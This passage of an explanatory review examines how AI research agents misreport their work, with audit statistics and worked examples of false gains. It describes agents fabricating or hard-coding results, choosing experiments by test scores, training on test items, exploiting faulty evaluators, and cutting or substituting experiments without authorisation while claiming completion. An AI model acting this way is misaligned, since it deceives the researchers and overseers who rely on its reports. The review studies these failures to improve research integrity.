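The chance that a paper contains at least one wrong claim is therefore about 64%. Two auditors of the same papers could correctly report different error rates, 2% if they count wrong claims and 64% if they count papers with at least one.

Real errors are not independent, so this formula cannot convert between per-claim and per-paper error rates. The papers that Chen and colleagues examined average about 48 claims each. If each claim independently had a 21.2% chance of being wrong, practically every paper would have at least one error. FabScore found fabricated claims in only 69 of the 144 papers, or 48%. Errors cluster because one fault can make many numbers wrong. For example, a script that generates random scores may fill an entire table. The MLR-Agent papers are an extreme case. Half of them contained a fabrication, and about half of all their claims were fabricated, so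 nearly all the claims in the faulty papers must have been fabricated.

The share of papers that pass an audit also depends on the pass mark. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4% of the integrity criteria in *Into the Unknown*, but only 60% of its papers met at least 90% of their criteria, and only 27% met all of them. Requiring a paper to meet every criterion makes sense if one false statement makes it unsafe to rely on, but that rule fails a paper with one bad number along with a paper that has no real experiment behind it. The 90% rule doesn't separate such papers very well either, because a paper that passes might still fail the criterion that matters most.

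Auditors also disagree about what counts as a discrepancy, most importantly when there is no evidence either way. Lee and colleagues can fail a submission for unverifiable claims, while Chen and colleagues put such claims in a separate category. Counting them as failures would have raised Chen and colleagues' overall rate from 21.2% to 50.0%, and their rate for accepted conference papers from 11.7% to 80.2%. Lee and colleagues also penalise the use of held-out data in development, which FabScore would flag only if the paper's description contradicted the code.

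The audits also covered different agents and tasks. The AI Scientist papers in the FabScore collection came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which edited small programs that already worked. The agents in *Into the Unknown* used much newer models, but they had to design long studies of unanswered scientific questions and document them in detail, which gave them many more chances to misdescribe something. FabScore found fabrications in 13 of the 30 AI Scientist papers, and Claude Opus 5 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its submissions, but these results don't show that Opus 5 reports its work less reliably than GPT-4o.

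The reported rates also depend on how the auditors chose their papers. Chen and colleagues used only papers with available code, and they included equal numbers of accepted and rejected submissions from Agents4Science. Their finding that 70% of submissions contained at least one fabrication therefore applies to that sample, not the conference as a whole. None of these audits sampled the reports that agents write in everyday use at companies and laboratories, where the tasks are often shorter and a person may be supervising.

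### Whether newer agents misreport less

The best evidence on a trend comes from *Into the Unknown*, which tested every agent on the same problems, with the same criteria and judge. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic did better than their predecessors. OpenAI's Astra passed the integrity check on 11 papers, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 passed on none. Each company's models shared a harness, so the harness is unlikely to explain the improvement. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because their harnesses differ.

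But newer models do not always report their work more carefully. Opus 5 met a smaller share of the integrity criteria than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

The samples are also small, since each agent wrote only one paper for each of the 15 problems. If these were a random sample of such problems, Astra's 11 passes would be compatible with a true pass rate between about 45% and 92%, and an agent with no passes could have a true rate of up to about 20%. Chance could explain the gap between Astra and Sol, but not the gap between Astra and the six agents with no passes.

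ResearchArena, which used older models and human inspectors, gives some support to the ranking of the agents in *Into the Unknown*. In *Into the Unknown*, the two OpenAI models had the most passes, and Kimi K3 had the second-lowest share of criteria met. In ResearchArena, an OpenAI model running in Codex had the fewest discrepancies, and the agent from Kimi's developer had the most. This similarity makes it less likely that Astra's preferences as a judge produced the whole pattern, but it does not show how many of Astra's 11 passes a human judge would have confirmed.

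Extra time and hardware do not seem to explain the better results. Lee and colleagues compared each agent's longer and shorter runs and found no meaningful relationship between running time and the share of integrity criteria met. Zhang and colleagues gave Codex eight much faster processors for the topics that needed them, and the average review score of its papers fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26. Review scores are only a rough guide to integrity, but they would probably have risen if agents had been misreporting mainly because they lacked computing power.

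The kind of misreport may be changing as well as the amount. Hard-coded and simulated values were the largest single cause of fabrication in the FabScore collection, but hard-coded results turned up in only two of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown*. Newer agents may be less inclined to make up data, but these agents also worked under better conditions. They started with the real data and code, had substantial computing power, and were required to make every number traceable to a log. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents often generate mock data because they cannot find the real data, so these agents had less reason to do so. Giving old and new models the same task under the same conditions could separate the two explanations.

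More ordinary misreports were still common. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each had a mismatch between paper and code in all 15 of their submissions, and even Opus 5.5 had one in five.

The low rate for FARS is also encouraging but hard to interpret. FabScore found fabricated claims in three of FARS's 30 papers. In one, the agent reported a change of about 10 percentage points, but its results file recorded 2.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS did well because it uses more advanced models and divides the work among several agents. They could not determine which models it uses, so they could not tell how much either factor contributed.

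Astra's 11 passes are also weak evidence of the quality of its research. Only one of its papers included everything the instructions required, and none met the scientists' standard. Its integrity results are the best of any agent in the study, but by its own grading about one in four of its papers contained a violation.

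## How a gain that is not there comes to be reported

The invented classifier paper claims a gain of 1.1 points, from the old average of 71.0% to the new score of 72.1%. An agent can get a gap like that even if it copies every number correctly. The gap may be due to chance, which a few new runs will usually reveal. Repeating the runs won't help if the comparison is unfair or the measurement is faulty, because the gap will keep reappearing.

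### One run against one run

Suppose the classifier's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so about two-thirds of runs land within half a point of the average. Two runs of the same classifier will differ by 0.56 points on average. An agent that runs the old and new versions once each and finds the new one half a point ahead has learned very little, because a second run of the old version with a different seed would beat the first by at least that much 24% of the time.

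Noise also hides real gains. If the new version is truly 0.3 points better, a comparison of single runs still puts the old one ahead about a third of the time, and a comparison of three-run averages does so 23% of the time. A common approximation for the number of runs needed is:

runs per side ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ true gap)²

A conventional test at the 5% significance level needs about four runs per side to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.1 points, and about 44 per side for a gap of 0.3 points.

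*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how much agents' work varies from run to run. Coding agents were given a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late and asked to improve it. The results were scored on a million flights the agents never saw. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Each of six pairings of an agent and a language model did the task 52 times under fixed settings.

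The best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095 in average score, while the runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When two pairings on the same model had three runs each, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Switching to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, and with about 150 runs on each model there was little doubt that this difference was real. But if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

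These numbers come from one task and reflect the agents' different choices as well as random seeds, so they do not apply to other work. But a stored baseline score can be unreliable elsewhere too. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, reran an unchanged coding agent on the same 128 programming tasks, and its success rate changed by 1.17 points. A new version compared with the stored score could have appeared about a point better or worse without any real difference.

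### The best of many trials

The classifier agent trained 20 variants once each and kept the best. Assume that none of the 20 changes has any effect, so each score is a random draw around 71.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 0.93 points

The agent should therefore expect its best variant to score about 71.9% even if it has discovered nothing. The lead it actually reported, 1.1 points, is 2.2 standard deviations. A single useless variant has a 1.39% chance of leading by that much, so the chance that at least one of 20 does is:

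1 − (1 − 0.0139)²⁰ ≈ 0.24

| Useless variants tried | Average lead of the best one | Chance of a lead of 1.1 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.58 points | 7% |
| 10 | 0.77 points | 13% |
| 20 | 0.93 points | 24% |
| 50 | 1.12 points | 50% |
| 100 | 1.25 points | 75% |

A reader who believes the agent tried one variant will use the first row and conclude that luck is an unlikely explanation. The right row is the fourth, but the reader can't know that if the paper leaves out the other 19 variants.

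Some variants probably do help a little. Suppose their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, half that of the noise. The best of 20 will then lead by about 1.04 points on average, but only about 0.21 points of that lead is real. The leader is still a sensible choice to test next, but its winning score tends to overstate how much it helps. Rerunning it with a new seed avoids this bias, because nobody selected the new run for its score.

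InnovationEval shows this in real agent work. In this Epoch AI test, agents submitted the best of many nearly identical runs for each dataset, and little of their gain remained once selection outside the task's scope was removed.

In Nguyen's experiments, three changes to a small coding agent were selected after leading their initial trials by between 1.0 and 6.2 points. Each change then got one test on new tasks, with a passing rule fixed in advance. Two of the leads vanished, with measured changes of −0.35 and −0.39 points. The third change gained 4.10 points and may well be real, but it narrowly missed the required level of statistical confidence. AI agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and did the analysis, while a human approved the use of machines and the release. Agents can evidently report a failed confirmation when the protocol requires a confirmation test.

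Keeping the best of several attempts can also be worthwhile. In the flight experiment, keeping the best of three rule-abiding programs raised the typical score on unseen flights by 0.0081. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could score each finished program to within about 0.0005, far less than the usual difference between programs, so the programs they kept really were better. That supports a claim about the saved program, but it does not show that the agent that wrote it is better than another agent. The classifier paper likewise makes a claim about a method when its evidence concerns one trained model.

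### Choosing by the test score

Agents should choose between versions on validation data, not on the held-out test set. But in automated research, the software that picks the most promising experiment may also have access to the test results. Selection on the test set then happens by default, whatever the agent writes in its paper.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether test scores affect which experiment Agent Laboratory and the second AI Scientist choose. This is the study by Nihar Shah's group that Undark reported on. The researchers invented a task that the language models could not have seen in training, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They took five experiments from each research project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version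 of each set with the test scores reversed, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Software that ignored the test scores would choose the same experiment from both versions.

Each system made 200 choices from the original sets and 200 from the reversed ones.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
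|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist went from never choosing the worst experiment to choosing it nearly half the time. Only the test scores changed, so they must have caused the shift. Agent Laboratory was less sensitive to the scores, and still chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores more often than any other.

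The test does not measure how much this selection inflated the scores in finished papers. The inflation depends partly on the size of the test set. If five equally good classifiers are each about 80% accurate, chance differences in which items a 10,000-item test includes can raise the best score by at most about half a point on average. With 500 items, the average gain could be as much as two points. So selection may do little harm on a large test set but could produce an entire reported improvement on a small one.

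Shah presented the findings at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, includes responses from two scientists behind the systems. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and said that current systems carry many disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. The article adds that researchers who feel pressure to publish may not check each step. Jeff Clune, a co-author of the AI Scientist papers, said the developers do not advocate publishing the systems' output as it is.

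Neither reply, as NDTV reports them, disputes the selection test. It is reasonable to ask users of experimental software to supervise it, but a user who reads only the finished paper cannot see which experiments the software discarded, or that it looked at the test scores first. Luo and colleagues recommend releasing the logs and code with the paper, and they also built a classifier to detect such problems from them. NDTV's statement that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly goes further than the study, which describes undisclosed synthetic and cut-down datasets but does not establish that disappointing results prompted them.

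Some agents use the test set more directly. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to train a small language model to do well on a given test. Agents running on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 often evaluated the model, read which test items it had failed, wrote training examples to cover them, and evaluated again. Of the 24 rule violations found for these two models, 22 involved training data written from test items. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 broke the rules much less often. In three of their four violations, they reran the same recipe with different seeds and kept the best result.

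In the flight experiment, five of the 312 runs trained on a labelled file that the rules reserved for evaluation. These runs scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695, so anyone who simply picked the highest score would have picked a run that broke the rules. The scores were accurate, because no agent had seen the final test flights. The extra data came from the same year as those flights and may have improved the programs, but it would be wrong to credit the gain to a better method.

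Even a gain that was measured fairly may be narrower than it sounds. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the agents' delay-prediction programs on flights from the year after the one the agents had tuned on, the programs kept only about a third of their improvement over the starting code.

### Unequal baselines

A gain is the difference between two scores, so an agent can produce an apparent gain by putting less effort into the old method. The classifier agent took the best of 20 runs of its new design and compared it with the old design's average. If it had also taken the best of 20 runs of the old design, luck would have helped both equally, and the expected difference would have been zero if the new design had no real effect.

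Settings can affect a score more than the choice of random seed does. Suppose the old classifier would reach 71.9% with a better learning rate, but the agent tuned the learning rate only for the new one. Most of the apparent gain then comes from the tuning, which would have helped either design. Repeating the runs with new seeds will not reveal this, because the untuned old classifier will score about 71.0% every time.

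A study by Rodrigues and colleagues, which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite, compared a language model's advice on settings for models of tabular data with a conventional search program. Once the search started from the same default settings and had the same budget, the language model's advice gave no measurable improvement on held-out data.

Another way to prevent a weak baseline is to give the agent no control over it. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five award-winning or highlighted conference papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each paper's code, leaving the data, the older methods and the evaluation scripts. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the older methods' published scores. An agent running on GPT-5 made three attempts at each paper, with a limit of 12 hours and $10 of language model use per attempt.

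The agent beat the strongest baseline in one of 15 attempts. That attempt, on explaining the predictions of time-series models, also beat the human researchers' own withheld method by the benchmark's overall measure. But the agent beat the baseline on only one of two versions of the main score, and reporting that version alone would have made the paper look more impressive. The agent reached 0.589 against the baseline's 0.448 on that version, and 0.525 against 0.573 on the other.

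The attempts also varied widely. On a task in which a model learns new categories without forgetting old ones, the three attempts averaged 30.8% accuracy and the best reached 80.4%, compared with a baseline of 86.8%. A reader would think the agent was close to the baseline or hopeless depending on whether they saw only the best attempt or only the average.

A lack of ideas does not fully explain these results. In a further trial, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea of the withheld method, and it still fell short of the baselines, often because it could not get the experiments to work. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and later agents would probably do better. But ResearchGym is a reminder that beating a properly run baseline is hard, so a steady stream of reported gains should arouse some suspicion.

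An agent can also choose which datasets to test a method on. When Luo and colleagues offered the second AI Scientist 20 datasets, 18% of its choices came from the easiest group. When they also showed it the best previous score on each dataset, that rose to 47%. Easy datasets make a method's accuracy look high, but they don't necessarily make it look better than older methods, which also score well on them. The score is most misleading when the paper reports it without a comparison.

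### Faulty evaluators

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. This system used language models to write and repeatedly refine kernels, small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. Sakana AI claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the equivalent operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

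Outside users soon tested the published kernels and found that some of the largest speed-ups were false. The evaluator was supposed to time each kernel and check that it produced the right answer, but a flaw in how it handled memory let some kernels pass the check without doing the full computation, so they ran faster. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem, strengthened the evaluator and said it would revise its paper.

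In such a case, the measured times could be accurate and the agent could report them faithfully. Rerunning the same kernel with the same evaluator would have shown the same speed-up. Finding the fault took a different check by people who had not built the evaluator.

Evaluator faults do more damage when an agent searches through many candidates. If one kernel in a thousand happens to exploit a loophole, a search that keeps the fastest will find it and refine it. A few exploits can also dominate an average. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which the model gamed the scoring in seven of 164 attempts at one set of tasks. Counting those seven as successes would have put o3's score well above that of human experts.

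Less dramatic faults are harder to notice. Nguyen found that a detail in a model's name caused the software to mislabel tool output when passing it back to the model. The agent still finished its tasks and received ordinary scores, so the error was not visible in the success rate. Nguyen later measured the effect of four such differences from the official setup and detected no change in the success rate; the largest estimated effect was a fall of 2.1 points. A faulty evaluator therefore does not always produce a false gain, but a plausible score is not evidence that the evaluator is working correctly.

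Evaluating on too little data can also raise a score. In one trial, Luo and colleagues deliberately corrupted 30% of the test labels, so a classifier should have scored no more than about 70%. Agent Laboratory reported 71.0%, but it had scored its classifier on only part of the data, where the chance selection of examples can easily add a percentage point.

### Why most claimed gains can be false

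Even if each individual test is reasonably good, most of the gains an agent claims can be false when real improvements are rare. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes, of which 10% really help. Its test detects half of the helpful changes, and 20% of the useless ones pass by luck. The agent will then report 50 real gains and 180 false ones:

50 ÷ (50 + 180) ≈ 22%

A false-pass rate of 20% is easy to reach. An agent that tries 20 useless variants and reports the best has a 24% chance of a lead of 1.1 points or more, which looks convincing on its own.

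If the agent retests each passing change once, using new runs, and keeps only those that pass again, it keeps half of the 50 real gains (25) and 20% of the 180 false ones (36). The share of kept changes that are real gains rises to 25 out of 61, or 41%.

| Situation | Real gains claimed | False gains claimed | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 10% of changes help | 50 | 180 | 22% |
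| The same, plus one independent repeat | 25 | 36 | 41% |
| The same, plus a stronger repeat | 45 | 9 | 83% |
| One test, 50% of changes help | 250 | 100 | 71% |

The stronger repeat in the third row detects 90% of helpful changes and passes 5% of useless ones. An agent can approach these rates by using more seeds, which only the 230 changes that passed the first test need. The ordinary repeat uses less compute but rejects half of the real discoveries.

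These figures depend on the repeat being independent. An agent that repeats a test until it passes is again picking the best of many trials. A neglected baseline or a faulty evaluator also invalidates the calculation, because a false gain from either will tend to pass the second test as easily as the first.

The share of changes that help is the hardest number to estimate. GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 attempts on ResearchGym, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%, and each attempt was a whole research project rather than a single change. The share might be well above 10% for small adjustments to a neglected program, and could be below 10% for changes to a training recipe that experts have spent years improving.

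### Claimed gains checked against logged results

Shi and colleagues examined agents' logs to see how often a claimed improvement was real. They collected 119 existing runs on 12 tasks from three benchmarks and linked what each agent stated to what it had run.

They converted every log into a sequence of steps, each with an action, the output it returned and the agent's notes. A language model then read five steps at a time and picked out actions and statements, such as beliefs and predictions. It had to support each item with an exact quotation, and a program discarded any item whose quotation was not in the log. For questions that span several steps, such as whether an experiment tested a particular prediction, the model answered three times and they took the majority answer.

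A program then linked each statement to the actions that tested it. A statement was marked "untested" until an action returned evidence that supported or contradicted it. If an agent wrote that a new optimiser was faster, the claim would stay untested, even if the agent repeated it, until an action such as a training run returned relevant evidence.

This linking shows what the agent concluded from each experiment. Two of the benchmarks, the nanoGPT speedrun and Chip-Bench, also logged the true result of individual experiments, so Shi and colleagues could compare it with the agent's conclusion. In the nanoGPT speedrun, agents try to train a small language model faster than the standing record, and in Chip-Bench, they try to improve a hardware design. An experiment counted as a true improvement if it beat the best result so far in the same run.

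| What the agent concluded | Speedrun: beat the best so far | Speedrun: built on later | Chip design: beat the best so far | Chip design: built on later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 91% | 29% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No stated conclusion | 3% | 33% | 31% | 51% |

On the speedrun, results that the agents called improvements were much more likely than other results to be new bests, but five out of six were not. Shi and colleagues attribute this to noise, since running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. On chip design, experiments that the agent called improvements were no more likely to be new bests than those it said nothing about.

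The agent and the auditors probably did not always mean the same thing by "improvement", though. Suppose the original classifier scored 71.0%, the best version so far scored 72.1%, and the agent then tests a simpler version that scores 71.6%. The agent may call that an improvement over the original, and it could be right. The auditors would count the claim as false because the new version did not beat 72.1%. An agent might also mean that the change beat the previous attempt or improved a secondary measure such as memory use.

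Noise can make the auditors' figure too low or too high. If an experiment beats the best score so far by luck, the audit counts a false gain as real. A true improvement may also be missed because an earlier lucky score was higher. The safest reading is that 84% of claimed improvements on the speedrun and 71% on chip design were not new bests. Shi and colleagues describe these improvements as not "real", which goes somewhat further than the measurement.

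Different definitions cannot easily explain the chip-design result, however. Even if agents used "improvement" to mean better than the previous attempt, the experiments they claimed as improvements should have been new bests more often than the experiments they made no claim about. The result could be due to chance, since the analysis covered 150 chip-design experiments and agents reached a lasting conclusion on only about a quarter of those they launched, so the numbers may be small. But there is no sign in these data that the agents could tell which of their chip designs were new bests.

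These percentages are close to the 22% in the worked example, but they do not confirm its assumptions. Many combinations of rare improvements, weak tests and mismatched definitions would produce similar numbers.

### Building on a false gain

A false gain does more damage when the agent adopts it as the baseline for the next experiment. Suppose the classifier agent records 72.1% as its new baseline, although the winning variant's true average is still 71.0%. It then finds a change that really adds 0.5 points. Runs of this better version average 71.5%, and a single run has a 12% chance of reaching 72.1%, so the agent will probably reject the change.

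Another batch of 20 useless variants has a 24% chance of producing at least one score of 72.1% or higher, so the agent is about twice as likely to adopt a useless variant from that batch as to recognise the real improvement in a single run. Rerunning the winning variant with several seeds before adopting it would correct the baseline to about 71.0% and prevent both errors.

The speedrun agents rarely seem to have been so cautious. They built on 91% of the results they called improvements and only 20% of those they called failures. Of their 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on a claimed improvement that the logs did not support. Some of those follow-ups may still have been useful, because a change can be promising without setting a new best, but the agents were basing much of their later work on random variation.

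On chip design, the agents built on claimed improvements slightly less often than on results they had called failures (52% against 60%), so their mistaken conclusions had less influence on what they tried next. Whatever their training had taught them about claiming success, they do not seem to have relied much on their own claims when choosing the next experiment.

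## How the account of the procedure departs from what was run

The agent behind the classifier paper wrote that it had trained for 400 epochs, but training stopped at 320. The error could have arisen at several points between the plan and the finished paper.

A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work.

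| What happens | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent writes a plan and does not correct the description when the work changes | Transcripts document outdated descriptions, but that agents copy them from the plan is mostly inference |
| Something fails or costs too much, and the agent cuts or replaces part of the experiment | Documented in transcripts and reproduction attempts |
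| Early work drops out of the model's context or survives only as a summary | Inferred |
| The agent accepts a subagent's report as fact | Inferred |
| The agent copies a number from the wrong entry in a crowded results file | Numbers from the wrong entry are documented, but copying by hand is inferred |

### Which integrity checks the papers fail

*Into the Unknown* released all 540 of its judge's gradings, four for each of the 135 submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues combined them into 2,376 verdicts on individual integrity criteria and grouped the verdicts by what each criterion tests. Of these verdicts, 469 were failures, and they were very unevenly spread.

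| What the criterion tests | Checks failed |
|---|---|
| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
| The agent carried out the work it claims | 26% |
| The agent treated the baseline honestly | 8% |
| The agent did not report selectively | 5% |
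| Results are not hard-coded | 1% |

One agent claimed 400 epochs, the same number as in the classifier paper, when its logs showed 320. Another claimed ten seeds when it had run nine, and another described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. Such errors are hard to notice partly because the agents did something close to what they described.

GPT-6 Astra failed none of the checks on whether the paper matches the code, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16%, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%. The other six agents each failed between 56% and 84%.

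All these figures come from one judge, Astra, and would change with another. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, twice as many as Astra had. The 5% for selective reporting may also be too low, since a judge can only catch it by noticing runs that the paper leaves out. But a somewhat more lenient judge would not close the gap between the rates for misdescribed work (52%) and hard-coded results (1%).

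### Descriptions that go out of date

Research agents usually write a plan before they write code. The plan already lists datasets, settings and numbers of runs, as a method section does, so it is the easiest source to write the paper from. One agent reported 400 epochs but ran only 320, according to its logs. It most likely copied the larger number from a plan it had not corrected, though the logs don't show where the number came from.

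Agents often start with plans that are too ambitious. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested knew how much time and hardware they had but still planned experiments they never ran.

In one transcript that Lee and colleagues examined, a description went out of date during the work. The agent was building a model to predict where another model makes errors, using 17 features of each molecule, and partway through it added ten more. The paper's table of features still had 17 rows, and the agent went through several rounds of checking before it noticed, near the end of a session of about 2,500 steps. It then added the missing features in an appendix. The agent had used a program to insert several hundred values into the paper and had searched the text for leftover placeholders, but that search could not detect missing rows.

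The usual form of a scientific paper makes this worse. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a "storytelling tax" on all publication: research branches and doubles back, but the paper presents it as one straight line, without the failed experiments and rejected hypotheses. Language models have learned to write papers from examples like these. A standard method section includes details such as the number of epochs, but has no natural place to mention that the machine ran out of memory.

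Some evidence suggests that method sections are especially prone to error. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) had coding agents write scientific papers and counted the hallucinations in each section. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.0 per paper, including 5.4 in the method section. Codex averaged 10.2 with GPT-5, including 3.8 in the method section, and 3.0 with GPT-5.4, including 1.3. In all three cases the method section had more hallucinations than any other section, although it may also contain more checkable statements. GPT-5.4 made far fewer errors than GPT-5, but the proportion in the method section hardly changed.

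Outdated descriptions would be easier to catch if agents kept better records. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the files the task required, such as a plan timestamped before the evaluation or a training log for each seed. Without a dated plan, a checker cannot tell whether the method changed along the way.

### Cuts and substitutions

An agent may also change the experiment deliberately, because the original version failed or would take too long. In 21 of the 64 transcripts that Lee and colleagues read, the agent replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower aim, without permission. In 34, it recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or carried on instead of trying to fix it. Such changes become misreports when the agent still describes the original experiment.

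Some substitutions happen before the agent writes any code. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, describes an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash that had to reproduce the result of one specified method. It switched to a different method from the same paper because that one looked "the cleanest to implement", and it reported that method's number without ever measuring the specified one. In another run, an agent on MiniMax-M2.7 wrote its own version of a baseline, which scored 54.21% against the published 61.4%. Its notes listed the two scores one above the other, but it kept building on its own version, and the gap remained when the run ended.

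Claude Opus 4.8 made a more defensible substitution in *Into the Unknown*. It was adapting a method for simulating quantum systems to two layouts of qubits, and the task required runs on four test problems for each layout. The agent argued that on one layout the new method needed no extra operations and so would give the same circuit as a simpler method. It confirmed this on two of the problems. It skipped the runs for the other two, which needed the most computation, and wrote a script that filled in the missing results with the simpler method's.

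The agent's reasoning may well be correct, and it recorded the decision in its log. But its final check covered only the layout on which it had run everything, and it then reported a pass for "all 4 benchmarks × both topologies". Two steps after arguing that a run would give a certain result, the agent reported the work as complete. A physicist might accept the argument but would still want to know that the result came from an argument rather than a run.

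### Thirty attempts to reproduce known methods

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, studied substitutions when the right procedure was known. They had an agent try to reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning methods, one run each, in areas from image recognition to time-series forecasting. Before each run, the agent received a structured specification of the original paper's main claims, datasets, baselines and measures of success, along with limits on computing time, such as 18 hours on a laptop graphics card in the example they print.

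In what some researchers call methodological hallucinations, the program runs and produces plausible numbers, but the experiment no longer tests the claim. Running out of memory is a typical trigger. An agent can process fewer images at a time and add up the results, which leaves the experiment essentially the same. It can instead shrink the images from 256 pixels a side to 64. Both changes remove the error, but the second tests the method on different data.

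Yu and colleagues report that 93% of the 30 runs executed robustly, but only 13 (43%) were free of the faults the researchers were looking for. The other 17 had 33 faults in total.

| Fault | Runs affected (of 30) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped before finishing the experiment | 16 | It completed four of 12 planned conditions for an image generator, with a single seed |
| It changed the procedure without authorisation | 6 | It trained a summarisation model from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained version |
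| It left out or replaced an essential part of the method or comparison | 5 | It tested a language model on tasks of its own choosing instead of those in the paper |
| The experiment was too small for the method's advantage to appear | 4 | An image model that depends on large-scale pretraining lost to older designs without it |
| It saved results under an unexpected name | 2 | It wrote "acc" in one place and "accuracy" in another |

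The main idea of the summarisation model PEGASUS is a special form of pretraining. The agent could not download the pretrained model, so it trained one from scratch for three epochs on 50,000 examples. The result scored 32% below one older model and 55% below another, which reversed the original paper's ranking. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that PEGASUS does not work, even though the agent never tested the pretraining that was supposed to make it work.

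The clearest false report concerns PPO, a method for training programs by trial and error. The plan included tests on three simulated robots whose joints require continuous control, and all nine of those runs crashed. PPO succeeded on CartPole, a much simpler task in which the only actions are pushing a cart left or right. The research agent claimed success at continuous control based on that result.

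*Beyond Execution* claims that agents replace learned components with lookups that already contain the answer, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one attempt to reproduce a system that searches documents and then generates an answer from what it finds. According to the main text, the generator failed to compile and the agent substituted a function that looked up exact matches. According to the appendix, the generator answered from its own memory whenever the search failed, and was right 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the search succeeded. These are different faults, and only the first is a lookup. Stand-ins do occur elsewhere, since FabScore found simulated and hard-coded values, but this run does little to show how common they are.

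The 57% of runs with a fault is not a rate of misreporting either. Saving a score under the wrong name misleads nobody about the experiment, and the agent may have disclosed some of the other faults. Yu and colleagues' software also sorts faults into types by matching phrases such as "from scratch" and "time budget" in the verification results, which cannot show whether the agent disclosed the change. The study does establish that agents cut and replace parts of an experiment even when they have a written specification, and that a program finishing without errors is weak evidence that the agent followed it.

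A test of the checking software provides similar evidence. The software compares the scores with the original paper's, reviews whether the experiment supports the conclusion, and looks for the required components in the code. Removing the score comparison lowered Yu and colleagues' overall quality rating by only 0.7 points out of 100, while removing the review of the experiment's logic lowered it by 5.5. They designed the rating themselves, so the exact sizes of these drops mean little, but a larger drop from removing the logic review makes sense if an altered experiment can still produce a believable score.

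### Lost context and delegated work

A long session can produce more text than fits in a model's context. Many harnesses then drop the oldest material or replace it with a summary. If the summary wrongly records that the agent trained the classifier as planned, the model has no evidence of the error in its context, and the log of the actual run may be thousands of lines back in a file the agent never reopens.

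Lost context is a plausible and popular explanation for false method sections, but there is little direct evidence that it causes them. *ReproAgent* (2026), which presents a system for turning papers into working code, attributes unfaithful code partly to requirements that drift out of context during long runs, while the model fills in unstated details from its general knowledge.

One run is an ambiguous example. Claude Opus 4.8 was developing a method for choosing which measurement to take next. More than 1,500 steps in, it wrote in its notes that it had abandoned the technique in its original plan. A few steps later, it wrote "I misremembered", because the plan had specified the technique it was using. The mistake came late in a long session, which fits the theory, but nothing in the transcript excerpt shows that the plan had left the agent's context, and the agent corrected itself.

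A lapse of memory does not explain another error in the same run. The task called for ten seeds for every method. One baseline measures points on a regular grid and involves no randomness, so the agent ran it only once on each test function. Much later, the agent printed a count of the finished runs, which showed one run for the grid and ten for each of the other main methods. Its next message stated that all five methods had ten seeds, and it later repeated this in its log. The statement was false, although nine more runs of the grid would have given the same results.

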